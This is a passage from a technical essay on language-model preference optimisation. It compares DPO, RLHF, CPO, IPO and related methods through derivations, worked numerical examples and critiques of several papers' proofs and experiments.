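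A simple case contradicts the "only if" part. Suppose a prompt has just two responses, with δ_ref = −3, Δr = 1 and β = 1. The reference policy gives the better response a probability of 5%. RLHF raises δ to −2, or 12%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 73% of comparisons, and the DPO loss is smallest when β(δ − δ_ref) equals the reward gap of 1, so DPO also gives δ = −2. The condition fails, yet both methods give the same policy, which still favours the worse response.

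An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of δ*. It argues that the policies still differ because the DPO loss always falls as δ rises, so DPO would increase δ without limit while RLHF stops at δ*. The formal proof starts from the RLHF optimum, raises δ slightly and shows that the loss on the label "y_w beats y_l" falls. But the proof leaves out the comparisons that y_l wins. In the example, raising δ from −2 to −1 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 on labels that favour the better response, but increases it from 1.31 to 2.13 on the other 27%, so the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66.

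The proof also never uses the condition it is meant to prove necessary. If the same response won every comparison, DPO would increase δ without limit from any reference policy, including a good one, so the two methods would differ even where the theorem says they agree. The other half of the theorem, that the condition guarantees equivalence, relies on labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The argument does expose a real difference between DPO and RLHF, but the difference comes from labels that always favour the same response, which is the problem IPO addresses, and not from a poor reference policy.

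According to another appendix, RLHF would also favour y_l in such cases, but this trade-off is transparent, and users can correct it by lowering β or improving the reward model. DPO, by the same account, optimises a different objective without any sign of this in the loss curve. Lowering β, however, corrects DPO in the same way. At β = 0.2, the optimum in the example is δ = 2 for both methods.

The paper also claims that, during training, gradients vanish when the reference policy is badly wrong, leaving the policy trapped. But the weight on a pair's gradient depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so it starts at 1/2 however negative δ_ref is. The weight then shrinks as δ_θ rises. In the example it would be 0.05 by the time δ_θ reached zero, but at β = 0.1, a more usual setting, it would still be 0.43. A pair with δ_ref = −47 would have a weight below 0.01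 at that point, so progress on such pairs can be very slow. With Bradley–Terry labels, though, the shrinking weight also stops training at the correct δ.

Despite these objections, a weaker claim holds, that DPO trains a model to favour y_w more than the reference policy did. A low loss therefore does not imply that the model gives y_w the higher probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual preference accuracy as how often the policy shifts the ratio of two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference policy, towards the response that a judge prefers. In the example, the shift from −3 to −2 counts as a success because it is in the right direction.

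*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that the reference policy favours y_l enough to violate the condition on 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret because the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. The average of Δr/β was 0.20, so the average reward gap was 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model the better response would then win only 50.5% of the time. The standard deviation of δ_ref was much larger, about 47, so the violation rate is nearly the same as the share of pairs with a negative δ_ref. Many of those pairs may have a negative δ_ref simply because the winner is longer.

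### Constrained preference optimisation

The paper's remedy is constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a bonus, γ times the average δ over the preference data, to the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this objective, and approximating the optimal policy by the reference policy in one term, gives the loss

−log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − m), where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

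The margin m raises the optimal δ by m/β. In the two-response example, any γ above 0.09 makes the optimal δ positive. CPO therefore optimises a different objective from ordinary RLHF, one that favours preferred responses in absolute terms, so it does not restore the equivalence with RLHF.

The formula gives extremely large margins for whole responses. For a 100-token response with a log-probability of −120, 1/π_ref is about 10^52, so the gradient weight would stay at 1 on practically every pair instead of falling and bringing training to a stop. The experiments set γ to 0.25 and presumably rescaled the probabilities.

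With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. In a second experiment, the researchers made deliberately bad reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. With these reference policies, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A bad reference policy evidently hurts DPO, and a margin helps. But the results do not show whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because there was no RLHF run from the same reference policies, and the theory predicts that these would hurt RLHF too.

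### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it doesn't change when both fall by the same amount. Researchers have often observed that preferred responses become less likely during DPO training, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate when this happens in a single small training step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x). DPO moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so up to a common positive factor the two log-probabilities change by

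‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l for the winner, and g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² for the loser.

The winner becomes less likely if g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the responses are similar, because weight changes that make one less likely then also make the other less likely. With ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5, the winner's log-probability changes by −1 and the loser's by −4. The gap between the two log-probabilities never shrinks, because it changes by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is 3 here. The gap between the raw probabilities can shrink, although Jian and colleagues also state that it never does. If the winner has a probability of 0.5 and the loser 0.1, the same step changes these probabilities in proportion to −0.5 and −0.4, so the gap narrows.

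When both the winner and the loser become less likely, some other responses must become more likely. Jian and colleagues tested this by asking a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 11 × 12. They trained it to prefer five correct responses over five incorrect ones, leaving out the response that was originally most likely. The omitted response still became more likely, along with the correct ones. The experiment used one prompt and a very small model, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Jian and colleagues propose combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning and penalising steps in which the loser's gradient is larger than the winner's. If the winner's gradient is at least as large, the formula above guarantees that the winner does not become less likely.

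The optimal policy may require displacement, so displacement is not always a fault. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, B beats A, but RLHF lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 and A's from 0.50 to 0.18 because it raises C's. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation of displacement. When the data contain only mediocre responses, a model that generalises well can move probability to better responses absent from the data.

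Suppose the same three responses, A, B and C, start out equally likely, and a one-parameter policy gives them probabilities proportional to (1, e^θ, e^2θ). With β = 1 and comparisons of A and B only, DPO sets θ = 1, which gives the probabilities (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). Both responses in the data have become less likely. The policy is still exactly the RLHF optimum, because the true rewards happen to be 0, 1 and 2, which match the policy's exponents. If C's true reward were 0, the data and the trained policy would be the same, but training would have lowered the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.24.

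### Coverage and online training

RLHF's reward model can make the same mistake about C, since it learns from the same comparisons. But RLHF also applies its KL penalty to responses that the current policy generates. If no comparison includes C, a tabular policy can give C any probability below one without increasing the DPO loss. With the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), raising C to 0.9 while keeping the correct ratio of B to A produces a KL divergence of 1.16 nats, which RLHF would penalise.

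Song and colleagues explain the difference between DPO and RLHF in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. Global coverage requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to stay below some constant C for every policy. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Assuming that the reference policy generates the data, they prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, whereas RLHF needs only local coverage. Without global coverage, the policy that DPO learns can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, although DPO is derived from an objective that penalises that divergence.

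A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds. But the constant C must be at least 1/π_ref(y|x) for the least likely response, which makes it so large for long responses that the guarantee has no practical value. Local coverage can also be poor, because the ratio for an individual response can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is moderate. Good coverage also doesn't protect DPO against a restricted policy class, as shown by the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, where the reference policy is uniform and C is only 3.

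The theorem suggests a remedy that needs no new labels. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from new responses by the current policy. Song and colleagues report that HyPO achieved higher win rates than DPO at summarising Reddit posts while staying closer to the reference policy, and that it also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Another approach keeps training offline but replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which is more severe for large probability ratios.

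Methods called "online" differ in what they learn from new responses. HyPO uses them only to measure divergence, and RLHF scores them with a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. Online DPO collects new preference labels on responses from the current policy, which adds information that the original dataset lacked.

RLHF learns from the same preference data as DPO, so its advantage in many experiments is puzzling. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. They test several explanations and find most support for a gap between generation and verification. On many tasks, judging a response is easier than writing a good one, so a fairly simple reward model can capture the preferences. RLHF learns this model first, then searches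 only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. DPO must search a larger space of policies with the same data.

Shi and colleagues show how large this advantage can be. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features, and both methods can represent the solution. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n. A reward model can achieve an error of order (k log d)/n, but only if it is trained with a method suited to sparse problems. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. The advantage arises because the reward is simple in the reward model's parameters but not in the policy's. Shi and colleagues chose the task to make this contrast clear.

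Collecting new preference labels during training, as online DPO does, can bring DPO closer to RLHF. Shi and colleagues analyse a scheme that draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it, one further from the reference policy and one closer. Online DPO's gradient then approximates the gradient of the RLHF objective for each prompt. The approximation worsens when the rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them poorly. RLHF can still beat online DPO when the policy is restricted, as it does in one of their examples. But when the reward model and the policy are equally limited, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

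### Error bounds for DPO

Wills and colleagues combine several of these sources of error in one bound, which also covers preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. They treat DPO as a prediction problem in which the input is a pair of responses and the output is the winner. If the expected loss is ε above the lowest value that any predictor could achieve, then contextual preference accuracy is at most √(2ε) below its maximum. For example, an excess loss of 0.02 reduces accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

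The new ingredient is a measure of how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits. Let f(y_1, y_2) be the log-odds that y_1 beats y_2, that is, log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals the reward gap, so for any three responses

f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0.

The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when some reward function explains all the preferences. Cyclic preferences make it positive, but so can preferences with a consistent order. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the log-odds add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

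The excess loss of the best available policy is at most an approximation term, which shrinks as the network grows, plus 1/24 of the triangle-curl. For a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, with responses drawn uniformly, the triangle-curl is 2 and the second term is 0.083. The best reward function gives all three responses the same reward and has an excess loss of 0.074, so the bound is fairly tight here. If the true and predicted probabilities are also bounded away from 0 and 1, the excess loss is at least a positive constant times the triangle-curl. A larger network can therefore remove the approximation error, which AuxDPO addresses, but not the error due to the triangle-curl.

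With finite data, the bound gains two more terms, one that depends on the network's flexibility and one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The resulting bound is too loose to certify a real training run. If implicit rewards lie between −5 and 5, then even with 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the 1/√n term alone is 0.11, which allows accuracy to fall by 47 percentage points. The theorem also applies to simple feedforward networks with bounded outputs, not transformers.

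## DPO as a value function over tokens

The derivations so far treat a complete response as a single action. But a language model generates one token at a time, and PPO estimates a value at every token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive DPO again with tokens as the actions. The loss is the same, because log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y. They also interpret each term in that sum as the credit or blame due to one token.

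### The soft Bellman equation

In the token-level problem, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a_t is the next token, and each transition appends a_t to the text. This is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Each token can receive a reward r(s_t, a_t), although in RLHF usually only the last token does.

The soft value V*(s) is the most that any policy can expect to earn from state s onwards, counting future rewards minus the KL penalty. The soft Q-function Q*(s, a) scores a particular next token a in that state. The two functions satisfy

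Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) + V*(s_{t+1}),

V*(s_t) = β log Σ_a exp(Q*(s_t, a)/β),

with V* = 0 once the response has ended. Together they form the soft Bellman equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the maximum of Q* over actions, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. The optimal policy is π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q* gives

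β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t).

A token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value. Adding these terms over a response cancels every intermediate value, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and leaves the total reward minus V*(s_0), the value of the prompt. V*(s_0) equals β log Z(x) in the whole-response derivation and likewise cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses.

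### A two-token example

Suppose β = 1 and each response has two tokens, first A or B, then C or D. The reference policy chooses uniformly at each step. The reward, given at the end, is 0 for AC, 1 for AD, 1 for BC and 3 for BD. The value after A is log(0.5e⁰ + 0.5e¹) = 0.62, and the value after B is log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e³) = 2.43. The value at the prompt is log(0.5e^0.62 + 0.5e^2.43) = 1.89.

| Response | Reward | Credit for first token | Credit for second token | Total credit | Probability under π* |
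|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | −1.27 | −0.62 | −1.89 | 0.04 |
| AD | 1 | −1.27 | 0.38 | −0.89 | 0.10 |
| BC | 1 | 0.54 | −1.43 | −0.89 | 0.10 |
| BD | 3 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 1.11 | 0.76 |

Each total is the reward minus the prompt's value, 1.89. The best response has a reward of 3, which is the prompt's value plus credits of 0.54 for B and 0.57 for D. AD and BC have equal rewards and equal totals, but their credits differ. In AD, the first token lowers the value and the second recovers a little of it, whereas in BC the first token raises the value and the second lowers it.

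The four totals average −0.64, which is −KL(π_ref‖π*). Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to explain likelihood displacement. The average log-ratio over responses from the reference policy must fall below zero as soon as the policy changes. If developers first fine-tuned the model on the winners and it learned their distribution well, the winners are typical responses from π_ref, so their average log-ratio must fall too.

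The equations also connect DPO to search. Some systems search for good responses by expanding several partial ones and ranking them with a separately trained value function. If the policy is optimal, ranking partial responses by log-probability gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of reward so far, β log π_ref and future value. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts using beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five raised win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

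### When the values cancel

Both responses must start from the same prompt, or their V*(s_0) terms will differ. Both must also run to the end, where no future reward remains. If a length limit cut a response off after B, the sum would still contain the value 2.43.

The derivation also assumes that rewards are not discounted. Discounting is the common practice of multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ below 1. If both the judge and the policy discounted rewards this way, the values would still cancel, but the log-ratio at position t would have weight γ^t, so the loss would differ from DPO's.

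The remaining condition is that transitions are deterministic. This holds within a single response, because appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome. It can fail in a conversation, where the next state includes a user's reply, or when a model uses a search engine. The Bellman equation then contains the average of V* over possible next states, while the recorded conversation passes through only one of them. The differences between this average and the value of the state reached do not cancel, so DPO would credit the policy for good luck. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents, but their proof does not cover random replies or search results.

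### Logits as Q-values

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits l_a into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(l_a)/Σ exp(l). The optimal policy has the same form, with Q*/β in place of the logits. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. In this account, DPO adjusts the logits until that reward fits the preferences.

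They acknowledge that the correspondence has a gap, because adding the same number to all the logits in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the Q-values at the prompt are −0.07 for A and 1.74 for B, but logits of 0 and 1.81, or 100 and 101.81, produce the same policy. Differences between logits in one state therefore correspond to differences between Q-values, but the overall level of the logits can be arbitrary. The result also does not imply that a model is good, since a network with random weights is the optimal Q-function for some useless reward.

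Later work on Q-learning for language models treats the problem more carefully. *ShiQ*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports that applying a standard Q-learning update directly to the logits is ineffective. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the KL-regularised Q-function from newly generated responses and uses it to steer the reference policy.

### Reward shaping

Preferences between complete responses cannot reveal when a reward arrived. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. Replacing the reward r(s_t, a_t) with

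r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

changes the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). This replacement, known as potential-based reward shaping, changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. In the example, one judge might award all the points at the end. Another might award 2 points on seeing B, then subtract 1 for C or add 1 for D. The totals are the same, so both judges would produce the same data.

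DPO assigns credits of 0.54 to B and 0.57 to D in either case, because its credits are the original rewards shaped with Φ = V*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward. But the proof treats all shaped versions of a reward as equivalent, so it does not show that DPO recovers the reward the judge had in mind. Of these equivalent versions, DPO's credits are the one that measures how much each token improves the prospects of the response, which reinforcement learning calls an advantage.

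The credits also depend on responses that nobody compared. Suppose the data include every pair drawn from AC, AD and BD, but no pair containing BC. A tabular policy could give BC a probability of 0.5 and still match every preference exactly. The credit for B would then be 0.61, and the credit for D after B would be −0.09, even though D completes the best response.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove a related identity. The sum of a response's log-ratios up to any given token, multiplied by β, equals β log E[exp(r̂/β)], where r̂ is the implicit reward of the complete response and the expectation is over continuations sampled from the reference policy. The identity holds for any two language models, regardless of the loss used to train them.

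The running total is an exponential average, which lies between the mean and the maximum, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation. After B, for instance, the mean reward is 2, the maximum is 3 and the soft value is 2.43. They argue that lying between the two should make the score more accurate, because the mean tends to underestimate a step's value and the maximum tends to overestimate it. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the identity, which relates the running total to the model's own implicit reward, not the true reward.

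### Contrastive Preference Learning

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) question the usual model of how judges compare segments of behaviour in sequential tasks. That model assumes that judges compare each segment's partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching its goal, two segments that both fall short have the same partial return, but a person would presumably prefer one that moves towards the goal to one that moves away from it.

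Hejna and colleagues assume that judges compare regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. The probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is then

σ(Σ γ^t A*(segment 1) − Σ γ^t A*(segment 2)), where A* = Q* − V*.

With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, A* equals α log π*, where α is the weight of the bonus. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) replaces π* with the policy being trained and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. The resulting loss is much like DPO's, but with discounted log-probabilities instead of log-ratios. Keeping the KL penalty would restore the log-ratios.

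For complete responses to the same prompt, the two models of preference make identical predictions, because total advantage is total reward minus V*(s_0), which is the same for both responses. The kind of data DPO uses is therefore not enough to tell which model is right. The models make different predictions for unfinished responses. In the two-token example, A and B have each earned nothing so far, so a judge who compares partial returns would be indifferent. A judge who compares regret would prefer B with probability σ(0.54 + 1.27) = 0.86.

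The regret model also removes the need for deterministic transitions, because an advantage averages over what might happen next, but it assumes that judges know how an optimal policy would continue. On simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times faster and using a quarter of the parameters. A later method, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, measures regret for the policy that actually produced each segment, on the grounds that existing methods often treat segments as though an optimal policy had produced them.

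If people do judge by regret, developers may have misinterpreted their reward models. Knox, Adalgeirsson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that a reward model fitted to such preferences approximates the optimal advantage. Maximising the exact advantage still leads to an optimal policy, because it is a heavily shaped reward. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* extends the argument to chatbots. RLHF trains a chatbot to give the response with the highest score, without accounting for later turns of the conversation. This makes sense for a reward only when γ = 0, but for an advantage it requires no assumption about γ.

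### Supervised fine-tuning as implicit reward learning

Supervised fine-tuning on example responses involves no preferences, but Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that it too learns an implicit reward. They start from an imitation problem: minimise an f-divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, plus β KL(π‖π_ref). By convex duality, this is equivalent to searching for the reward r that minimises

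E_expert[f*(−r)] + max_π (E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)),

where f* is the convex conjugate of f, a function determined by the choice of divergence. The second term is the RLHF problem, and its maximum is V*(s_0). If f*(t) = t, the task becomes to maximise E_expert[r] − V*(s_0). By the telescoping identity, this is the average of β log(π/π_ref) over the expert's responses. Since π_ref is fixed, maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning.

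Wang and colleagues attribute f*(t) = t to total variation, but that formula holds for total variation only when t is between −1/2 and 1/2. Rewards can then differ by at most 1, a limit they leave out of their derivation. Suppose an expert chooses the first of two responses 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. Fine-tuning gives the first response a probability of 90%, while minimising total variation plus the KL penalty gives it only σ(1), or about 73%. Without the limit, f*(t) = t corresponds to requiring an exact match with the expert. The fine-tuned policy still has an implicit reward, as every policy does, but it does not solve the penalised total-variation problem.

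The paper also extends the result about logits, stating that during fine-tuning they equal Q-values plus a term C(s) that depends only on the state. (The proof also scales the Q-values by 1/β.) Wang and colleagues then propose estimating V*(s) as the log-sum-exp of the logits, which requires C(s) to vary less between states than the value does. Neither fine-tuning nor DPO enforces this, because C(s) does not affect the probabilities.

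To test the assumption, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on four parts of a dataset and used each model to score steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The four models ranked the steps almost identically, and the rankings also correlated positively with those of two other models, Llama 3 Instruct and Zephyr. But models with similar training could also have similar C(s). The experiment shows that the scores are stable, but it does not show that they are values, because it did not compare them with how often a step led to a correct answer.

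They recommend fine-tuning with a lower learning rate before DPO, because the loss contains no effective penalty for moving away from the reference model. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama 3 8B. The baselines were publicly released models, so other differences in training may have contributed.

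The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes similar results for next-token training in general. One is a proof that, if the training text comes from near-optimal experts, the logits are the optimal Q-function for a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a risk in using such a reward for further training, a "triviality" bias that arises when a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities serve as the reward. A policy that maximises log-probability one token at a time always picks the most likely token, even if it is bland.

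### Are the token credits accurate?

The first evidence was a single example, in which Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". A DPO-trained model's credits changed mainly at the altered words. Later examples are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which DPO gives nearly uniform credits, although it marks down several wrong tokens. In an arithmetic problem from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DPO gives high credits to line breaks but not to the key numbers.

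Chen and colleagues also used DPO's credits as rewards for training a model with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. The credits had no consistent advantage over a reward model that scores only complete responses. With PPO, average accuracy was 48.0% using the credits and 46.7% using the reward model. With REINFORCE, it was 47.6% using the credits and 48.6% using the reward model. Their own method, which trains a separate network to score tokens, reached 52.6% with PPO and 53.3% with REINFORCE.

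Nikulkov (2026) ran a larger test of the running totals in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. The models scored only the first half of each response in a pair, and Nikulkov measured how often the eventual winner had the higher score. The comparison included standard reward models and Nikulkov's own temporally coherent reward models (TCRM), which are trained so that the score at each token predicts the final score.

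| Qwen3 model size | Standard, half response | DPO, half response | TCRM, half response | Standard, full response | DPO, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| 8 billion | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 83.0% |
| 32 billion | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 82.6% |

DPO's running totals clearly contain information about unfinished responses, whereas the intermediate scores of standard reward models are close to noise. But DPO gains little from larger models and is less accurate on complete responses. Predicting the winner from half a response is also easier than locating a mistake. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in the steps of mathematical solutions, a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 43.2. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors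 and its accuracy on correct ones. TCRM scored 44.9 with the same base model, and a model nine times as large, trained on labels for individual steps, scored 78.3.

The credits also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) found limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest credits early in DPO training and those at the end. Credits fluctuated most where the reference model's next-token entropy was high, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and credit variance. A large credit may therefore reflect noise instead of a real preference.

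Se-DPO uses a small network to weight each token's log-ratio by the size of the token's credit and the reference model's entropy. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly, and Zhao and colleagues describe their loss as an approximation. Se-DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6% in one setting, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

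## IPO and the role of the Bradley–Terry assumption

The derivations so far use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preferences into rewards. The model fails when one response always beats another, because no finite reward gap gives a win probability of 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses what DPO does in this case. It proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses win probabilities directly and needs no reward.

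### A general objective

For a given prompt, let p(y beats y′) be the probability that a judge prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that supplies the rival responses y′. Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO, looks for the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function and τ is the regularisation strength, which earlier sections called β. The first term is an expected reward, because each response y earns g(y), the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) over rivals. The optimal policy therefore has the familiar form

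π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

Suppose Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p(y beats y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Ψ inverts the logistic function σ, so applying it to this probability gives r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, this version of ΨPO and DPO generally have different optima. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO still has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, for any preferences that have a finite best fit. The Bradley–Terry assumption is needed only to show that this fitted reward is the judge's true reward.

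Raheja and Pochhi use the name ΨPO more loosely, for any convex loss on the gap between two log-ratios, which is a different family from the objective above.

### Certain preferences

If y_1 always beats y_2, the log-odds are infinite and remain so when divided by τ. The optimal policy then gives y_2 a probability of zero for every value of τ, because the finite KL penalty in the objective cannot offset an infinite reward.

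Near-certain preferences cause a milder version of the problem. Raising a win probability from 0.990 to 0.996 adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73, so the objective rewards tiny improvements even when the win probability is already close to 1.

Small datasets make preferences look certain when they are not. If y_1 truly wins 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it with probability 0.51. With one label per pair, every preference looks certain. In the tabular case, DPO's loss has no finite minimiser whenever the responses to a prompt can be split into two groups, one of which wins every comparison with the other. This condition always holds for a prompt with a single labelled pair, but not for three labels that form a cycle, in which case DPO keeps the reference policy.

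RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model would also need infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay moderate. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### The IPO loss

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward for y is then p(y beats μ), its average probability of beating a rival, which always lies between 0 and 1. With h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as before, the optimal policy satisfies

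h(y) − h(y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)]/τ

for every pair. One way to find this policy is to minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. But the right-hand side contains averages over many rivals, whereas a dataset records only who won each comparison.

Azar and colleagues prove that one can replace the difference in averages with the recorded outcome I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For an individual pair, the expected value of I is p(y beats y′), which need not equal the difference in averages. The substitution still works because the left-hand side is a function of y minus the same function of y′, so if both responses come independently from μ, only each response's average record affects where the minimum lies.

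Each comparison enters the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. Writing Δ for h(y_w) − h(y_l), the two terms combine as

½(Δ − 1/τ)² + ½Δ² = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

The squared term on the right is the IPO loss. It pulls the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2τ) and pulls it back if it overshoots. (Some papers write the loss as (βΔ − 1)², which has the same minimum when β = 2τ.)

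Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and y_1 wins with probability p. DPO's optimal gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ, and IPO's is (p − ½)/τ. The table shows the probability that each optimal policy assigns to y_1.

| p | DPO, τ = 10 | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.80 | >0.99 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
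| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 | >0.99 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

When the preference is certain, τ has no effect on DPO but still controls IPO. For less certain preferences, comparing the methods at equal τ exaggerates their difference. When the responses are nearly evenly matched, the log-odds are about 4(p − ½), so a given τ regularises roughly four times as strongly in IPO as in DPO.

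The paper's experiments use three or four abstract responses rather than language models. In the first, the data contained one label for each pair among a, b and c, with a beating both others and b beating c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose a, whatever the value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. IPO cannot give all three pairs a gap of 1/(2τ), because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. Its loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(3τ) between a and b, 1/(3τ) between b and c, and 2/(3τ) between a and c. At τ = 1, the optimal probabilities of a, b and c are therefore 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

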